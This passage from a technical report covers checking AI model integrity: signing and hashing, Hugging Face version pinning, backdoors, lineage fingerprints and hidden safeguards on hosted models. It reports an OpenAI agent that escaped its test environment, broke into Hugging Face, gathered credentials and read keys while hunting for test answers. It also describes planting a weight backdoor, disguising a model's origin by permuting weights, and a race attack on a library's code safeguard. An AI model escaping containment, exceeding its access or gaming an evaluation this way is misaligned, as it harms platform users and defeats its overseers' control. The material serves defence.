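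| The identity provider | Sign as any of the provider's accounts | Each publisher that watches the log |
| Fulcio | Issue certificates in anyone's name and sign with them | Each publisher that watches the logs |
| Rekor | Give a signature a false time, deny that an entry exists, or show users different logs | Monitors that compare their copies of the log |
| Sigstore's root keys | Replace all of Sigstore's services with false ones | Possibly monitors, though Sigstore could not recover without the keys |

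In the second version of Rekor, the timestamp authority can falsify times instead of Rekor. The root keys have the strongest protection. Their holders keep them offline, in different places and organisations, and Sigstore describes a scheme in which three of five keys must sign any new top-level key.

### Hashing a terabyte of weights

Nearly all the time that signing takes goes into hashing. To speed it up, Meiklejohn and colleagues split large files into pieces C1 to Cn of one gigabyte each, hash the pieces in parallel, and hash the resulting list of digests:

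h = H(H(C1) || H(C2) || ... || H(Cn))

This structure is flatter than a Merkle tree, with every piece directly below the top. A one-terabyte file has 1,000 pieces. To prove that one piece belongs to the file, the publisher would have to supply the other 999 digests, which take up about 32 kilobytes. With a Merkle tree, the proof would need only ten hashes, or 320 bytes. The difference hardly matters to a hospital that downloads the whole model anyway.

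The list also lacks the prefix bytes used in a log's tree, so h can match the ordinary digest of a much shorter file. Changing the piece size changes h even if the file is the same, so the publisher and the user have to agree on the method. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the current library's documentation, users should keep the same settings for signing and verification. By default, this library puts one digest per file in the manifest. Publishers can choose one-gigabyte pieces, but the manifest then lists each piece's digest separately, so a user can see which gigabyte has changed.

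Meiklejohn and colleagues timed both methods on three machines, with 24, 64 and 128 virtual processors and 96, 120 and 240 gigabytes of memory. They used files from one byte to one terabyte and averaged five runs. Hashing a file in one go was faster up to about a megabyte, and the list was faster above that. On the largest machine, the list method took 800 seconds for the one-terabyte file. Saving that file had taken 4,151 seconds, so hashing added 19% to the time. They also hashed and signed complete repositories of open models on the same machine:

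| Model | Size (GB) | Hashing (s) | Hashing and signing (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 14.0 | 0.88 | 1.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.9 | 1.05 | 1.48 |
| Gemma 7B | 47.7 | 1.73 | 2.23 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 261.9 | 157.26 | 157.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 262.9 | 167.36 | 168.26 |
| Falcon 180B | 334.4 | 266.03 | 266.81 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,276.0 | 1,940.62 | 1,941.23 |

Mixtral is five and a half times the size of Gemma 7B but took about 90 times as long. Meiklejohn and colleagues saw the same jump in time when a single file exceeded the machine's memory, because Linux could no longer keep parts of the file in memory and had to read them from disk. The times for the small models are therefore a best case. At the 1.2 to 1.7 gigabytes per second measured for the large models, Gemma 7B would take around half a minute.

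Signing itself adds roughly half a second, most of it spent waiting for Rekor. Meiklejohn and colleagues report 478 to 602 milliseconds, although the differences between their timings range from about 0.4 to 0.9 seconds. Verifying adds about 6 milliseconds, but the user also has to hash the files, which takes 32 minutes for Llama 3.1 405B on a machine with 128 virtual processors.

The publisher signs each version once, but a company running many models may want to check them every time it loads them. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that hashing a 100-gigabyte model on ordinary processors can take several minutes, and that checking dozens of variants a day uses hours of computing. They propose hashing on the graphics processors that run the model and using a Merkle tree so that only the changed parts need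 rehashing after an update. This would also shorten the time between checking a file and loading it, when an attacker on the machine could replace it. CoSAI recommends verifying the model just before it is loaded from disk into memory.

### When every user gets the same version

Meiklejohn and colleagues claim that users who download a given version of a signed model can be sure they are "seeing the same version as everyone else". When Google announced the library's first stable release, it made the stronger claim that public logging makes split-view attacks impossible. Both claims hold only under certain conditions.

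Users have to verify the signature themselves. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* also gives them the option of trusting the model hub to do it, but a hospital that looks only for a "signed" label on the hub's page is relying on the same hub that delivered the files.

The log must also show everyone the same entries. The hospital's offline check uses the tree head in the bundle, and a log that shows different entries to different users could supply a tree head that nobody else has seen. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* reports that the second version of Rekor has built-in witnesses, which make this much harder if the user's software requires the witnesses' signatures.

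A publisher can equivocate even with a single honest log. Rekor accepts any number of entries from one account, so the publisher could log two different manifests for version 3 of a model and get a valid inclusion proof for each. To detect this, someone has to find both entries and recognise that they concern the same version.

The Go checksum database logs each module's name and version, which makes it easy to tell a new version from a conflicting copy of an old one. Rekor's second version does not store attestations, and Sigstore tells publishers to keep them with the files. Without the manifests, a monitor can see that the supplier's account signed two things, but not whether they are two versions, two products or two conflicting copies of one release. Even the manifests may not be enough to tell. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and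 colleagues, 2025) presents a standard format for the manifest and bundle, but lists the model's version among the planned additions.

The missing version number also matters for rollback. If none of the signed files gives a version, someone can offer version 2 of the X-ray model as version 3 and pass every check. The supplier can fix this by adding a file with the product's name and version to the directory, since the manifest covers every file there. The hospital then has to read that file, and it still needs an up-to-date statement of which version is the latest.

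### Stolen accounts and rogue insiders

If a thief takes over the engineer's account, Fulcio issues a genuine certificate and the hospital's check passes. But the thief leaves an entry in Rekor under the supplier's name that the supplier did not make. Sigstore provides a program, rekor-monitor, to find such entries. Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs* describes how the owner of a stolen account can also use the program to search a range of the log, list the false signatures, and narrow down when the theft happened.

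Publishers need to check that the monitor covers model signatures, because Sigstore's threat model describes a version that recognises account names only in entries of type "hashedrekord". The model-signing project wraps its manifests in a different format, for which Rekor has another entry type. In December 2025, Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* reported that the security firm was preparing the monitor for production and adding support for the second version of Rekor. Some publishers already want to monitor the log for their own releases. NVIDIA moved its AICR software project to the new log mainly to watch for entries under its release identity that no release had produced.

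A monitor raises the alarm only after the thief has signed, so it does not help a hospital that installs the false model within the hour. Recovery is also awkward. A talk at KubeCon (2025), a cloud software conference, pointed out that nobody can remove an illegitimate entry from Rekor and that most people would rather keep their account name than abandon it. The supplier can publish a list of digests that users should reject, but the offline check consults it only if the hospital arranges this. Much of Sigstore's advice is therefore about preventing the theft, above all by requiring a second proof of identity at login. However, Fulcio cannot check through the login protocol whether an account has this protection.

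A rogue insider with access to the signing account can release models as if the company had signed them, and the log only gives the company a chance to find out. Sigstore's announcement also claims that logging stops this, which is too strong. Sigstore's threat model is more careful and says that a signature does not guarantee that the signer should have signed. Moving the signing from a person to an automated job helps only if few people can start the job. The *security model* of PyPI, the main repository of Python packages, warns that this kind of signing is no substitute for limiting who can trigger a release.

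An insider can also alter the weights before anyone signs them. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite press reports that ByteDance fired an intern in 2024 for interfering with a model's training. Signing the finished model would not have exposed this kind of sabotage. CoSAI recommends signing at the end of training and again at publication, so that comparing the two manifests reveals any change in between.

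### Files that the manifest must list

A model's answers depend on more than its weights, so the manifest has to list every file that can affect those answers. For a language model, this includes the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbered pieces that the network takes as input. If someone swaps two entries in the tokenizer's table, the network receives one word in place of another. Many releases also have adapters, small files of additional weights that modify a base model, and templates, which wrap fixed text around each user's message. An altered template can insert an instruction that the user never sees. The manifest must also cover any code that runs when the model loads. Some weight files, notably those in Python's pickle format, can run code on loading, and CoSAI gives the example of an organisation that refuses such files even if they have a valid signature.

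A file in the download that is missing from the manifest should make the check fail. In *Signature verification*, its instructions for Granite models, IBM asks users to make sure before verifying that they have not added, removed or modified any files. By default, the library skips only the files of the version-control program git, and it stops with an error if it finds a symbolic link, a pointer that could lead to a file elsewhere. Users can also set it to ignore other paths. The documentation's example ignores README.md, which is usually harmless. But if a supplier left the template out of the signature so that its staff could edit it freely, every user would have to ignore it too, and an attacker could then change it without affecting the signature.

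The opposite mistake, leaving out a file the model needs, is harder to notice. Suppose version 3 of the X-ray model consists of the old weights and an adapter that corrects the missed fractures. If someone deletes the adapter after signing, the check fails because the manifest lists a file that is missing. If the supplier's release job leaves out the adapter before signing, the manifest doesn't list it. The check then passes, because every listed file matches and the signature is valid, but the hospital's model still misses those fractures.

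Miao, Dai and Li (2026), in *H-CRSPV*, study this gap in releases that consist of several parts, where someone decides late in the process which evidence to submit. In their example, a publisher merges a base model with two adapters and has to prove several things about the result, such as that it rounded the numbers as prescribed. An untrustworthy party can submit valid proofs of some steps and leave out the others. The usual check asks whether every submitted object e in a set S is valid:

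for every e in S, Verify(e) = 1

An empty set passes this test. Miao and colleagues add the condition that the objects together cover a list of requirements R, fixed before anyone selects the evidence:

Covered(S) = R

Miao and colleagues built 36 releases, each with something missing. Checking each object separately did not catch any of them. When given a list of required objects, their system rejected all 36 and accepted the six complete releases. Three comparison systems that also had the complete list did just as well, so the list is enough to catch these omissions. The objects were mostly proofs about calculations, but a publisher can do the same for files by announcing in advance which ones every release must contain. The list still has to be correct, and Miao and colleagues trust whoever registers it.

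Separate signatures on a base model and an adapter do not show that the publisher meant them to be used together. Spoczynski and Melara point out that deployed systems may combine models, adapters and prompt templates on the fly, and that current systems cannot efficiently attest to such combinations. When the supplier knows the combination in advance, it can sign one manifest that lists the digests of all the parts. The user's manifest does not include settings that stay on a provider's servers.

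### Three classes of signed claims

CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claims that a publisher can sign. An integrity claim gives the model's digest, which users can check by hashing the files. A provenance claim describes how the publisher made the model, for example that it trained version 3 on a certain collection of X-rays. A property claim describes a feature of the model itself, such as the share of fractures it finds in a standard test.

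A signature on a provenance or property claim proves who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since, but the claim may still be false. CoSAI relies on reputation to deter false claims, because a signer cannot easily deny having made one and users can stop trusting that signer. This works best for claims that somebody can later test. For instance, a hospital with the right images could repeat the fracture test, but it usually cannot repeat the training.

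The guidance also describes three levels of maturity. Organisations first sign each model as a single object, then link the signatures of derived models to those of their base models, and finally attach structured provenance and enforce policies on it automatically. The OpenSSF format mainly serves the first level. It reserves a place for further statements, but Maruseac and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that support for them was still to come.

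### Adoption and the case against signing now

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published the model-signing format in June 2025. It works with Sigstore, with certificates from a company's own authority, or with a plain key. Only the Sigstore option includes a public log.

NVIDIA, the largest early adopter, does not appear to use the log for its model catalogue. According to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025. Users download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then run the standard verification program, and none of the commands involves a log. The check shows that NVIDIA signed the files, but NVIDIA could sign two different sets of files for the same version and no public record would reveal it. The certificate also comes from NVIDIA's catalogue service, so an attacker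 who controlled that service could give new users a false certificate with a matching signature, although users who had kept the real certificate would notice.

IBM uses Sigstore for its Granite models, with an account on IBM's own login service, but labels the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a more automatic prototype, in which Google's hub Kaggle signs each model during upload under the uploader's Kaggle identity, records the signature in Sigstore's log, and shows the result on the model's page. Other tools check signatures when a model is used, including one that Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many servers.

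Earlier attempts to get publishers to sign voluntarily had little success. Hugging Face, the best-known model hub, lets publishers sign their uploads with keys they manage themselves. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face had such signatures. Those studies predate the Sigstore library, so they can't show how many publishers would use it. PyPI also let authors sign their Python packages, but few did, and many of the signatures could not be verified. PyPI dropped the feature in 2023. Maven Central, a repository for Java software, requires packages to be signed.

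Meiklejohn and colleagues also respond to what they consider the most reasonable opposing view, which is that open models have more urgent problems than tampering, that the tools change too quickly for a signing standard to be worthwhile yet, and that any workable solution adds too much overhead. They reply that attackers are already exploiting these weaknesses, that signing added little overhead in their measurements, and that model hubs can introduce it first, without waiting for the training software to stabilize.

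The reply about time is convincing for publishers, since half an hour is negligible next to the effort of training a model with 405 billion weights, but it is less convincing for users who verify often. Leaving the work to hubs addresses the worry about unstable tools, but it can weaken the protection. Meiklejohn and colleagues note that signing is seamless if the hub also acts as the identity provider, as in the Kaggle prototype. In that case, anyone who takes over an uploader's account automatically gets a valid signature with each upload, and an attacker who controls the hub's login service can sign as any of its publishers. Publishers could still find the false entries in Rekor, but only if they monitored the log, and automatic signing was meant to spare them that kind of work.

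## Model files changed on Hugging Face

Few publishers on Hugging Face sign their models, so most people who download one have only the hub's own identifiers to tell versions apart. These identifiers are digests, so anyone who keeps them can later check a file without trusting the hub. By default, however, downloads use the name "main", and the owner can change which files that name points to.

### Commit identifiers and movable names

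Hugging Face keeps models in repositories based on Git, a program that software developers use to store every version of their code. Each upload creates a commit, Git's record of all the files at that moment. Git hashes every file, lists the names and hashes in a record called a tree, and hashes the tree. In slightly simplified form, it then computes

commit identifier = H(tree hash || previous commit identifier || author || date || message)

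and writes the result as 40 hexadecimal characters. Because each identifier depends on the previous one, it fixes all earlier versions as well as the current one. If the hospital noted an identifier in March, it can start from the newest commit in June and follow the chain back. If it reaches the March identifier, the supplier has only added versions. The check needs one record per commit, where a log's consistency proof needs only a few hashes, but that hardly matters for a model with a few dozen versions.

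Weight files are too large for Git to handle well, so the hub stores them separately. In place of each one, it puts a short text file in the repository that gives the weight file's SHA-256 digest and size. The hub also shows this digest on the weight file's web page.

Git's identifiers use an older hash function, SHA-1, for which researchers published a collision (two different files with the same hash) in 2017. Git has since adopted a variant that detects data made with the known attack. Nobody has created a different file with the same SHA-1 hash as a given existing file, so the weakness helps a dishonest publisher more than an intruder. The hospital should therefore keep the SHA-256 digest of every file along with the commit identifier, in case of a dispute with its supplier.

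In a download command, the "revision" is the version to fetch. According to a reply in the forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, it can be a branch, a tag, a proposed change or a commit identifier, and the software translates it into one exact commit.

| What the hospital asks for | What it should get | Who can change that |
|---|---|---|
| The branch "main" | The newest upload | The owner, with every upload |
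| The tag "v3" | The commit that the owner labelled v3 | The owner, by deleting the tag and creating it again |
| A commit identifier | One exact set of files | Nobody, though the owner can make the files unavailable |

Developers call the last option pinning. A pinned download stays the same until somebody edits the command, so the hospital also has to check for new versions itself, or it will keep using a model with a known fault.

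Owners can also rewrite a repository's history. The documentation of HfHub, a third-party program for managing repositories, lists a command that squashes a branch's past commits into a single one, and labels it destructive. An owner may have a legitimate reason to do this, because every old version of a large model takes up many gigabytes of storage. But afterwards the hospital can no longer follow the chain from "main" back to its March identifier, and it cannot tell whether the supplier was saving space or hiding a version. A failed consistency proof in a transparency log is evidence of a fault because the operator has promised never to alter old entries, but owners on the hub make no such promise.

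The hub controls the servers, so it could change what any name points to or send different files to different users. Copying the whole repository with Git exposes a substituted file because Git recomputes the hashes. Someone who downloads a single file through a browser has to hash it themselves to detect a substitution. If two hospitals received different files under the tag "v3", they would struggle to prove this to anyone else, because an ordinary web download doesn't include a signed statement from the hub or the owner.

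Unlike model repositories, Hugging Face's Storage Buckets have no commit history. They are meant for files that do not need versions, and their contents can change, so a user's own digests may be the only record of what a bucket held last month.

### The intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's own systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the agent used a malicious dataset to run code on a processing machine, then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agent it was. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the attack ran from 9 to 13 July and that OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking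 skills, and they had escaped the test environment to look for the answers.

Users urgently needed to know whether the agent had altered any models. Hugging Face wrote that it had found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces". (Spaces are small applications that run on the hub.) It made a stronger claim about its own software, saying it had verified its container images and published packages as clean. Finding no evidence of tampering gives less assurance than verifying that files are clean, and Hugging Face did not explain how it had searched the models.

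Hugging Face gave more detail on 27 July in a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), whose summary Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face said investigators had recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions. The only customer content the agent had accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to the test, and no other public models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

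This is plausible because the agent was looking for test answers, and changing other people's models would not have helped it find them. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the report also told Forlini that the agent had made every destructive call to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the action. But the agent could have done damage. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that it obtained write permissions, reached a small set of source-code repositories and read a store containing 136 keys. Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that had shipped, and no database writes from the machines it examined. Dubach calls these findings bounded because they depend on which logs and machines the investigators examined.

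### Checking a model against digests from before the breach

Suppose the hospital recorded the commit identifier and the SHA-256 digests of its X-ray model on 1 July. On 20 July, it downloads the same commit again and hashes the files. If the digests match, the files are the same as on 1 July. This check works whatever the intruder did in between, and even if Hugging Face's logs are incomplete, because the hospital's record of the earlier digests was never on the hub's machines. The hospital must hash the files itself, since an intruder who can replace a file may also be able to replace the digest shown on the file's web page.

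A match on 20 July does not show what the hub sent on 12 July, because an intruder could have swapped a file for a day and then restored it. If the hospital installed a copy that weekend, it has to hash that copy to check it. The hospital's result also does not cover other users, who might have received different files.

If the digests do not match, the likely cause depends on which version the hospital requested. If it pinned the commit, the hub sent the wrong bytes or the download was damaged, and a second attempt will usually show which. If it requested "main", the supplier may have published an update. However, an intruder who had stolen the supplier's access token could also upload an altered model, which would appear in the history as an ordinary new version. The hospital can look up the new commit and ask the supplier whether it made the upload, since only the account owner can reliably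 recognise a commit that it did not make. Hugging Face advised all users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

Many people had suitable evidence without having planned for a breach:

| What a user had from before 9 July | What the user could check alone | What the user still had to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A list of SHA-256 digests | Whether each file still had the same bytes | That the list itself was safe from the intruder |
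| A pinned commit identifier in a program | The same, by copying the repository with Git and comparing the weights with the digests it contains | SHA-1, for the link from the identifier to those digests |
| An old copy of the model | The same, by hashing both copies | That nobody had altered the old copy |
| Nothing | Whether the download matched what the hub listed now | Hugging Face's logs, its investigators and its account of what they found |

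Someone who first downloaded a model on 14 July had no older digest to compare it with, and no warning until the disclosure two days later. Such a user could still look for an older digest elsewhere, such as in a signed manifest or another organisation's records. The publisher could also hash its original files and announce the result. The holder of a digest needs a timestamp to convince a third party that the digest predates the breach, because anyone could write a list of digests in August and date it 1 July.

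An outside group could have checked a large part of the hub in this way if it had recorded digests in advance. Ten thousand models of 15 gigabytes each come to 150 terabytes. At the 1.2 to 1.7 gigabytes per second that Meiklejohn and colleagues measured for large models, one machine would hash them in 24 to 35 hours. Downloading them over a ten-gigabit connection would take about as long. Checking a random sample takes less time but is likely to detect only widespread tampering. If 1% of the models had been altered, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of them. If the intruder had altered just one of the ten thousand, the chance would be only 3%.

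Rohit Valia, chief executive of Tumeryk, told SC Media that he recommended testing open models for changes in behaviour. Such tests are a better option than hashing for a user who has earlier test results but no earlier digest. If the user has an earlier digest, hashing is quicker and catches every change. Neither method can show what the intruder read, because copying the five datasets would not have changed their bytes or digests.

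### Identical weights under different Pythia labels

Digests have also exposed a mistake that involved no attacker. The research group EleutherAI released the Pythia family of language models with checkpoints from many stages of training so that others could study how models develop. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) used eight checkpoints from each of six Pythia models, ranging from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Before using any file, Xun's program hashed its weights and required all the hashes in a model's series to be different, since training should change the weights between checkpoints.

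The Pythia-2.8B series failed this check because files with different checkpoint labels contained identical weights. Xun also cites a user's March 2026 report on EleutherAI's GitHub page that the files for steps 0 to 6,300 were identical byte for byte. Three of the eight steps in Xun's study (1,000, 2,000 and 4,000) fall within that range. Without the check, the experiment would have measured the same weights three times and recorded no change in early training. The files had normal sizes and loaded without errors, so looking at their sizes or loading them would not have revealed the problem.

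Xun also found files that were copies of those from a sister model at the same training step. EleutherAI had trained the sister model on data with repeated documents removed, so anyone comparing the two models to measure the effect of the repeated documents would have found none. Researchers have to compare hashes across both series to detect this, because the copied files can all differ from each other.

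An independent audit that Xun cites traced five generations of copies and found that the original series was intact and the latest was corrupted. Xun's program detected the corrupted series before the study used it to produce any of the data behind its conclusions. Xun replaced the affected manifests and took all measurements of Pythia-2.8B from a pinned revision verified as intact.

This use of digests compares the files only with each other, so it needs no trusted record from the past, but it finds duplicates and not wrong labels. If someone had shifted every file by one place, so that the weights from step 2,000 appeared under step 4,000, no two hashes would have matched and the series would have passed. EleutherAI would have had to publish a digest for each step at the time of training to rule that out. Hashing the weights rather than the whole file also matters, because a different date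 in the file's header would hide duplicate weights.

### A check and a load that saw different files

A hospital can also make the mistake of checking one version of a repository and loading another. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reported in July 2026 that researchers at Zafran Security had found this fault in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. The library has about seven million downloads a month.

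Some repositories contain program code as well as weights. The Diffusers library is meant to refuse to run such code unless the user has allowed it. In the faulty versions, the library requested the configuration file, checked whether it called for custom code, and then made a second request to the hub to load the model. An attacker who changed the configuration between the two requests could pass the check with a harmless file and have the library run malicious code from the changed version.

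Zafran measured the gap between the two requests at about 0.3 seconds, and the attack worked only on a user's first download, before the library had saved a local copy. An attacker can hardly time a change to hit one particular hospital, but can hit some user of a popular repository by trying repeatedly. If a model gets 10,000 first-time downloads a day, or 0.116 per second, an average of 0.116 × 0.3, or 0.035, are between the two requests at any moment. An attacker who briefly uploads a malicious configuration and then restores the old one can therefore expect about one victim for every 29 attempts. With 100,000 first-time downloads a day, the rate rises to about one for every three. Someone who looked at the repository later would find the normal configuration on "main", although the history would show the extra commits unless the attacker had squashed it.

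Pinning both requests to the same commit identifier closes this gap, because an upload between them creates a new commit with a different identifier. A request for "main" gets whatever commit the branch points to at that moment. A hospital that checks digests faces the same problem if it verifies one download and then starts the model by its name on the hub, since the software may fetch the files again. It should load the local copy it verified.

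Pinning does not help against the other Diffusers flaws that Zafran found. In one, if the user had not specified any custom code, the library mistakenly looked for a file named "None.py" and ran it if it existed. The safeguard did not check for that file, so the attack worked even if the repository never changed. A signed manifest would expose the file if an attacker had added it after signing, but not if the publisher had included it from the start. Another flaw let code run when the user loaded a model from a local copy. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Hugging Face fixed the identified flaws in version 0.38.0, released on 1 May, by moving the safeguard to the point where the library loads the code. The release came six weeks after Zafran reported the first two flaws. Zafran also disclosed a similar flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models.

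### Backdoors before and after the first digest

Comparing digests reveals any change made to a model after its publisher announced the digest, however small. In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by changing 0.019% of its parameters, all in six tensors. They also provide a program that detects the tampering before the model is loaded. Given a digest for each tensor of the original release, a clean copy passes such a check and the altered copy fails only at those six tensors. The check has to cover the entire model because the digests of all the other tensors would match.

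The result depends on having a digest of the clean model. If an employee of the supplier plants a backdoor in the X-ray model a week before release, the supplier will hash and sign the altered files, and every tensor in the hospital's copy will match the signed digests. An honest mirror, an independent witness and a timestamp would all confirm the same altered files.

A backdoor can also arrive with an update. When the supplier announces version 3, the hospital expects a new digest. Retraining usually changes nearly every weight, so a comparison with version 2 shows differences in all eight tensors of the small example model, whether or not somebody has added a backdoor. The new signature is valid, and the supplier did make the new log entry.

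Such a comparison is more useful if the publisher announces which parts an update changes. If version 3 is supposed to differ only in T7 and T8, a new leaf hash for T6 contradicts the announcement, and the hospital can ask for an explanation before installing the update. This limits where an unannounced change can be hidden, but the backdoor could still be in T7. Inspecting the weights may not reveal it, because cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that some planted backdoors cannot feasibly be detected that way.

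### Lineage fingerprints

Many models on Hugging Face are modified versions of others. Fine-tuning a model, which means training it a little further for a particular purpose, gives it a new digest that shows no connection with the original. A lineage fingerprint is a statistical test of whether two models have a common ancestor. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes one that uses only the models' weights.

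Their method applies to residual networks, a design that includes most current language models. Such a network consists of blocks, and each block adds a correction to the numbers it receives. In a simple case, the block computes the correction with two weight matrices, W_in and W_out. Multiplying them gives a square matrix M = W_out W_in with d rows and d columns. Thakur and Khoury split it into two parts:

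M = (tr(M)/d) I + E

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries of M, I is the identity matrix, and E is the remainder. Training produces a large identity part in all these networks, even unrelated ones, so that part is not evidence of ancestry. The method discards it and compares the remainders by flattening each E into a vector and computing the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

A small example shows why the identity part has to go. Take three models with one block each:

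```
Original          Fine-tuned copy      Unrelated model

M = [-3   1]      M = [-3.1   1.1]     M = [-2  -1]
    [ 2  -1]          [ 1.9  -0.9]         [ 1  -3]

E = [-1   1]      E = [-1.1   1.1]     E = [0.5  -1  ]
    [ 2   1]          [ 1.9   1.1]         [1    -0.5]
```

Comparing the full matrices gives the original and the unrelated model a similarity of 0.67, only because both have large negative numbers on the diagonal. Comparing what remains after removing the identity part reduces that similarity to 0, while the fine-tuned copy still scores 0.997 against the original. In a test on small language models, Thakur and Khoury found that removing the identity part reduced the false similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

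For a network with many blocks, the method finds the best match between the blocks of the two models and then averages the similarities of the matched blocks. Related models score close to 1 and unrelated ones close to 0. The verifier also scores the original against n models that other people trained independently, and accepts a suspect as related only if it scores higher than all of them. If the suspect is another independent model, its chance of passing this test is at most 1/(n + 1).

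Thakur and Khoury tested the fingerprint on two sets of small models they had trained. One contained 30 related and 22 unrelated pairs of simple networks, and the other contained 21 related and 24 unrelated pairs of language models with about 30 million weights. The related models had undergone changes such as fine-tuning, rounding to lower precision, or the removal of up to 70% of their weights. The unrelated ones included models trained from fresh weights to imitate the original's answers. In both sets, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair. The method also correctly sorted ten public models with the architecture of Meta's LLaMA-2 into three descendants and seven independent models.

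Simpler comparisons of the weights did equally well on the simple networks, but they are easier to fool. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder the rows of W_in and the columns of W_out in the same way. The model computes exactly the same answers as before, but its digest changes and a weight-by-weight comparison no longer finds much in common. If P is the reordering, the new product is

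(W_out Pᵀ)(P W_in) = W_out W_in = M

so the fingerprint stays the same. On the small language models, it was also 76 times faster than the nearest competing method that withstood this kind of disguise.

These results are strong for models of this size, but they rest on few comparison models. With seven independent models, as in the LLaMA-2 test, the bound on the probability of a false match is one in eight. Lowering it to 1% would require 99 models from separate training runs, and several descendants of one ancestor do not count separately. The models must also have the same number of blocks and the same width, and there may not be that many large models that do. By comparison, the chance that two different files have the same SHA-256 digest is negligible.

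Fingerprints can show whether two models are related even when all their digests differ. If the supplier claims that version 3 is a fine-tuned version 2, the hospital can test the claim. If another company sells the same model under its own name after some extra training, the supplier can use the fingerprint as evidence. But the score is the same whichever model came first, so it cannot detect a rollback from version 3 to version 2.

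A high score is not evidence that a model is unaltered. The test is designed to ignore changes that leave most of the weights' structure intact, which probably include a backdoor that affects 0.019% of the parameters. The verifier also needs the full weights of both models, not just a digest of one.

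## Hosted models changed under an unchanged name

On 9 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a language model that customers use over the internet without receiving the weights. On the same day, it gave a small group of vetted partners another model, Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the release, both models have the same weights. Fable 5 has additional safeguards, including some that control which model answers a request.

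These safeguards use classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for certain topics. Anthropic's launch post listed these topics as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). If a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. The company reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Users could therefore know about these substitutions from the first day.

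Anthropic described another restriction, on requests about building advanced language models, in its 319-page system card but not in the launch post. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage. Anthropic wrote that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would give a less effective answer rather than hand the request to another model. Its methods could include prompt modification, which changes the text the model receives; steering vectors, which are sets of numbers added to the network's intermediate results to push its answers in some direction; and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights, often extra ones, and leaves the rest unchanged. A user who received a weakened answer could not tell. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than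 0.1% of organisations.

AI researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic reversed the decision the next day and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, as in the other categories. Developers calling the model from their own programs would get a refusal with a reason or, if they chose, an answer from Opus 4.8 with the switch recorded in the response.

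Anthropic said it restricted Fable 5 because it feared the model would help other developers build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that the company cited national security, including the risk that foreign adversaries would use Claude to improve their chips. (The same article describes the hidden safeguard as a switch to a weaker model, which contradicts the original system card.) Anthropic said it hid the restriction to save time. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time, while a hidden one can have a narrower target and cause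 fewer false alarms.

On 11 June, Anthropic replaced the passage in the system card. A changelog at the front records the replacement, but reading the original wording requires an old copy or a quotation such as Willison's. A publisher that logs digests of its models should therefore also log digests of the documents that describe them. A user with the 9 June file could then prove that it was genuine.

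### Equal weights and unequal answers

If Anthropic had published a digest of Fable 5's weights at launch, Mythos 5 would have had the same digest. Replacing the hidden restriction with a visible one would not have changed it. Prompts and steering vectors are not part of the weights, and this kind of fine-tuning can store its extra weights in a separate file.

The system card shows that safeguards and instructions can change how a model performs. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. On SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, they scored 80.3% and 80%. Anthropic explains that Fable 5 scored slightly lower on some tests because its safeguards passed certain requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also found that the new model had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discuss suicide and self-harm. It largely addressed this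 by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, the instructions the model receives before each conversation there. Because that improvement is in the prompt, a digest of the weights would not reveal its removal.

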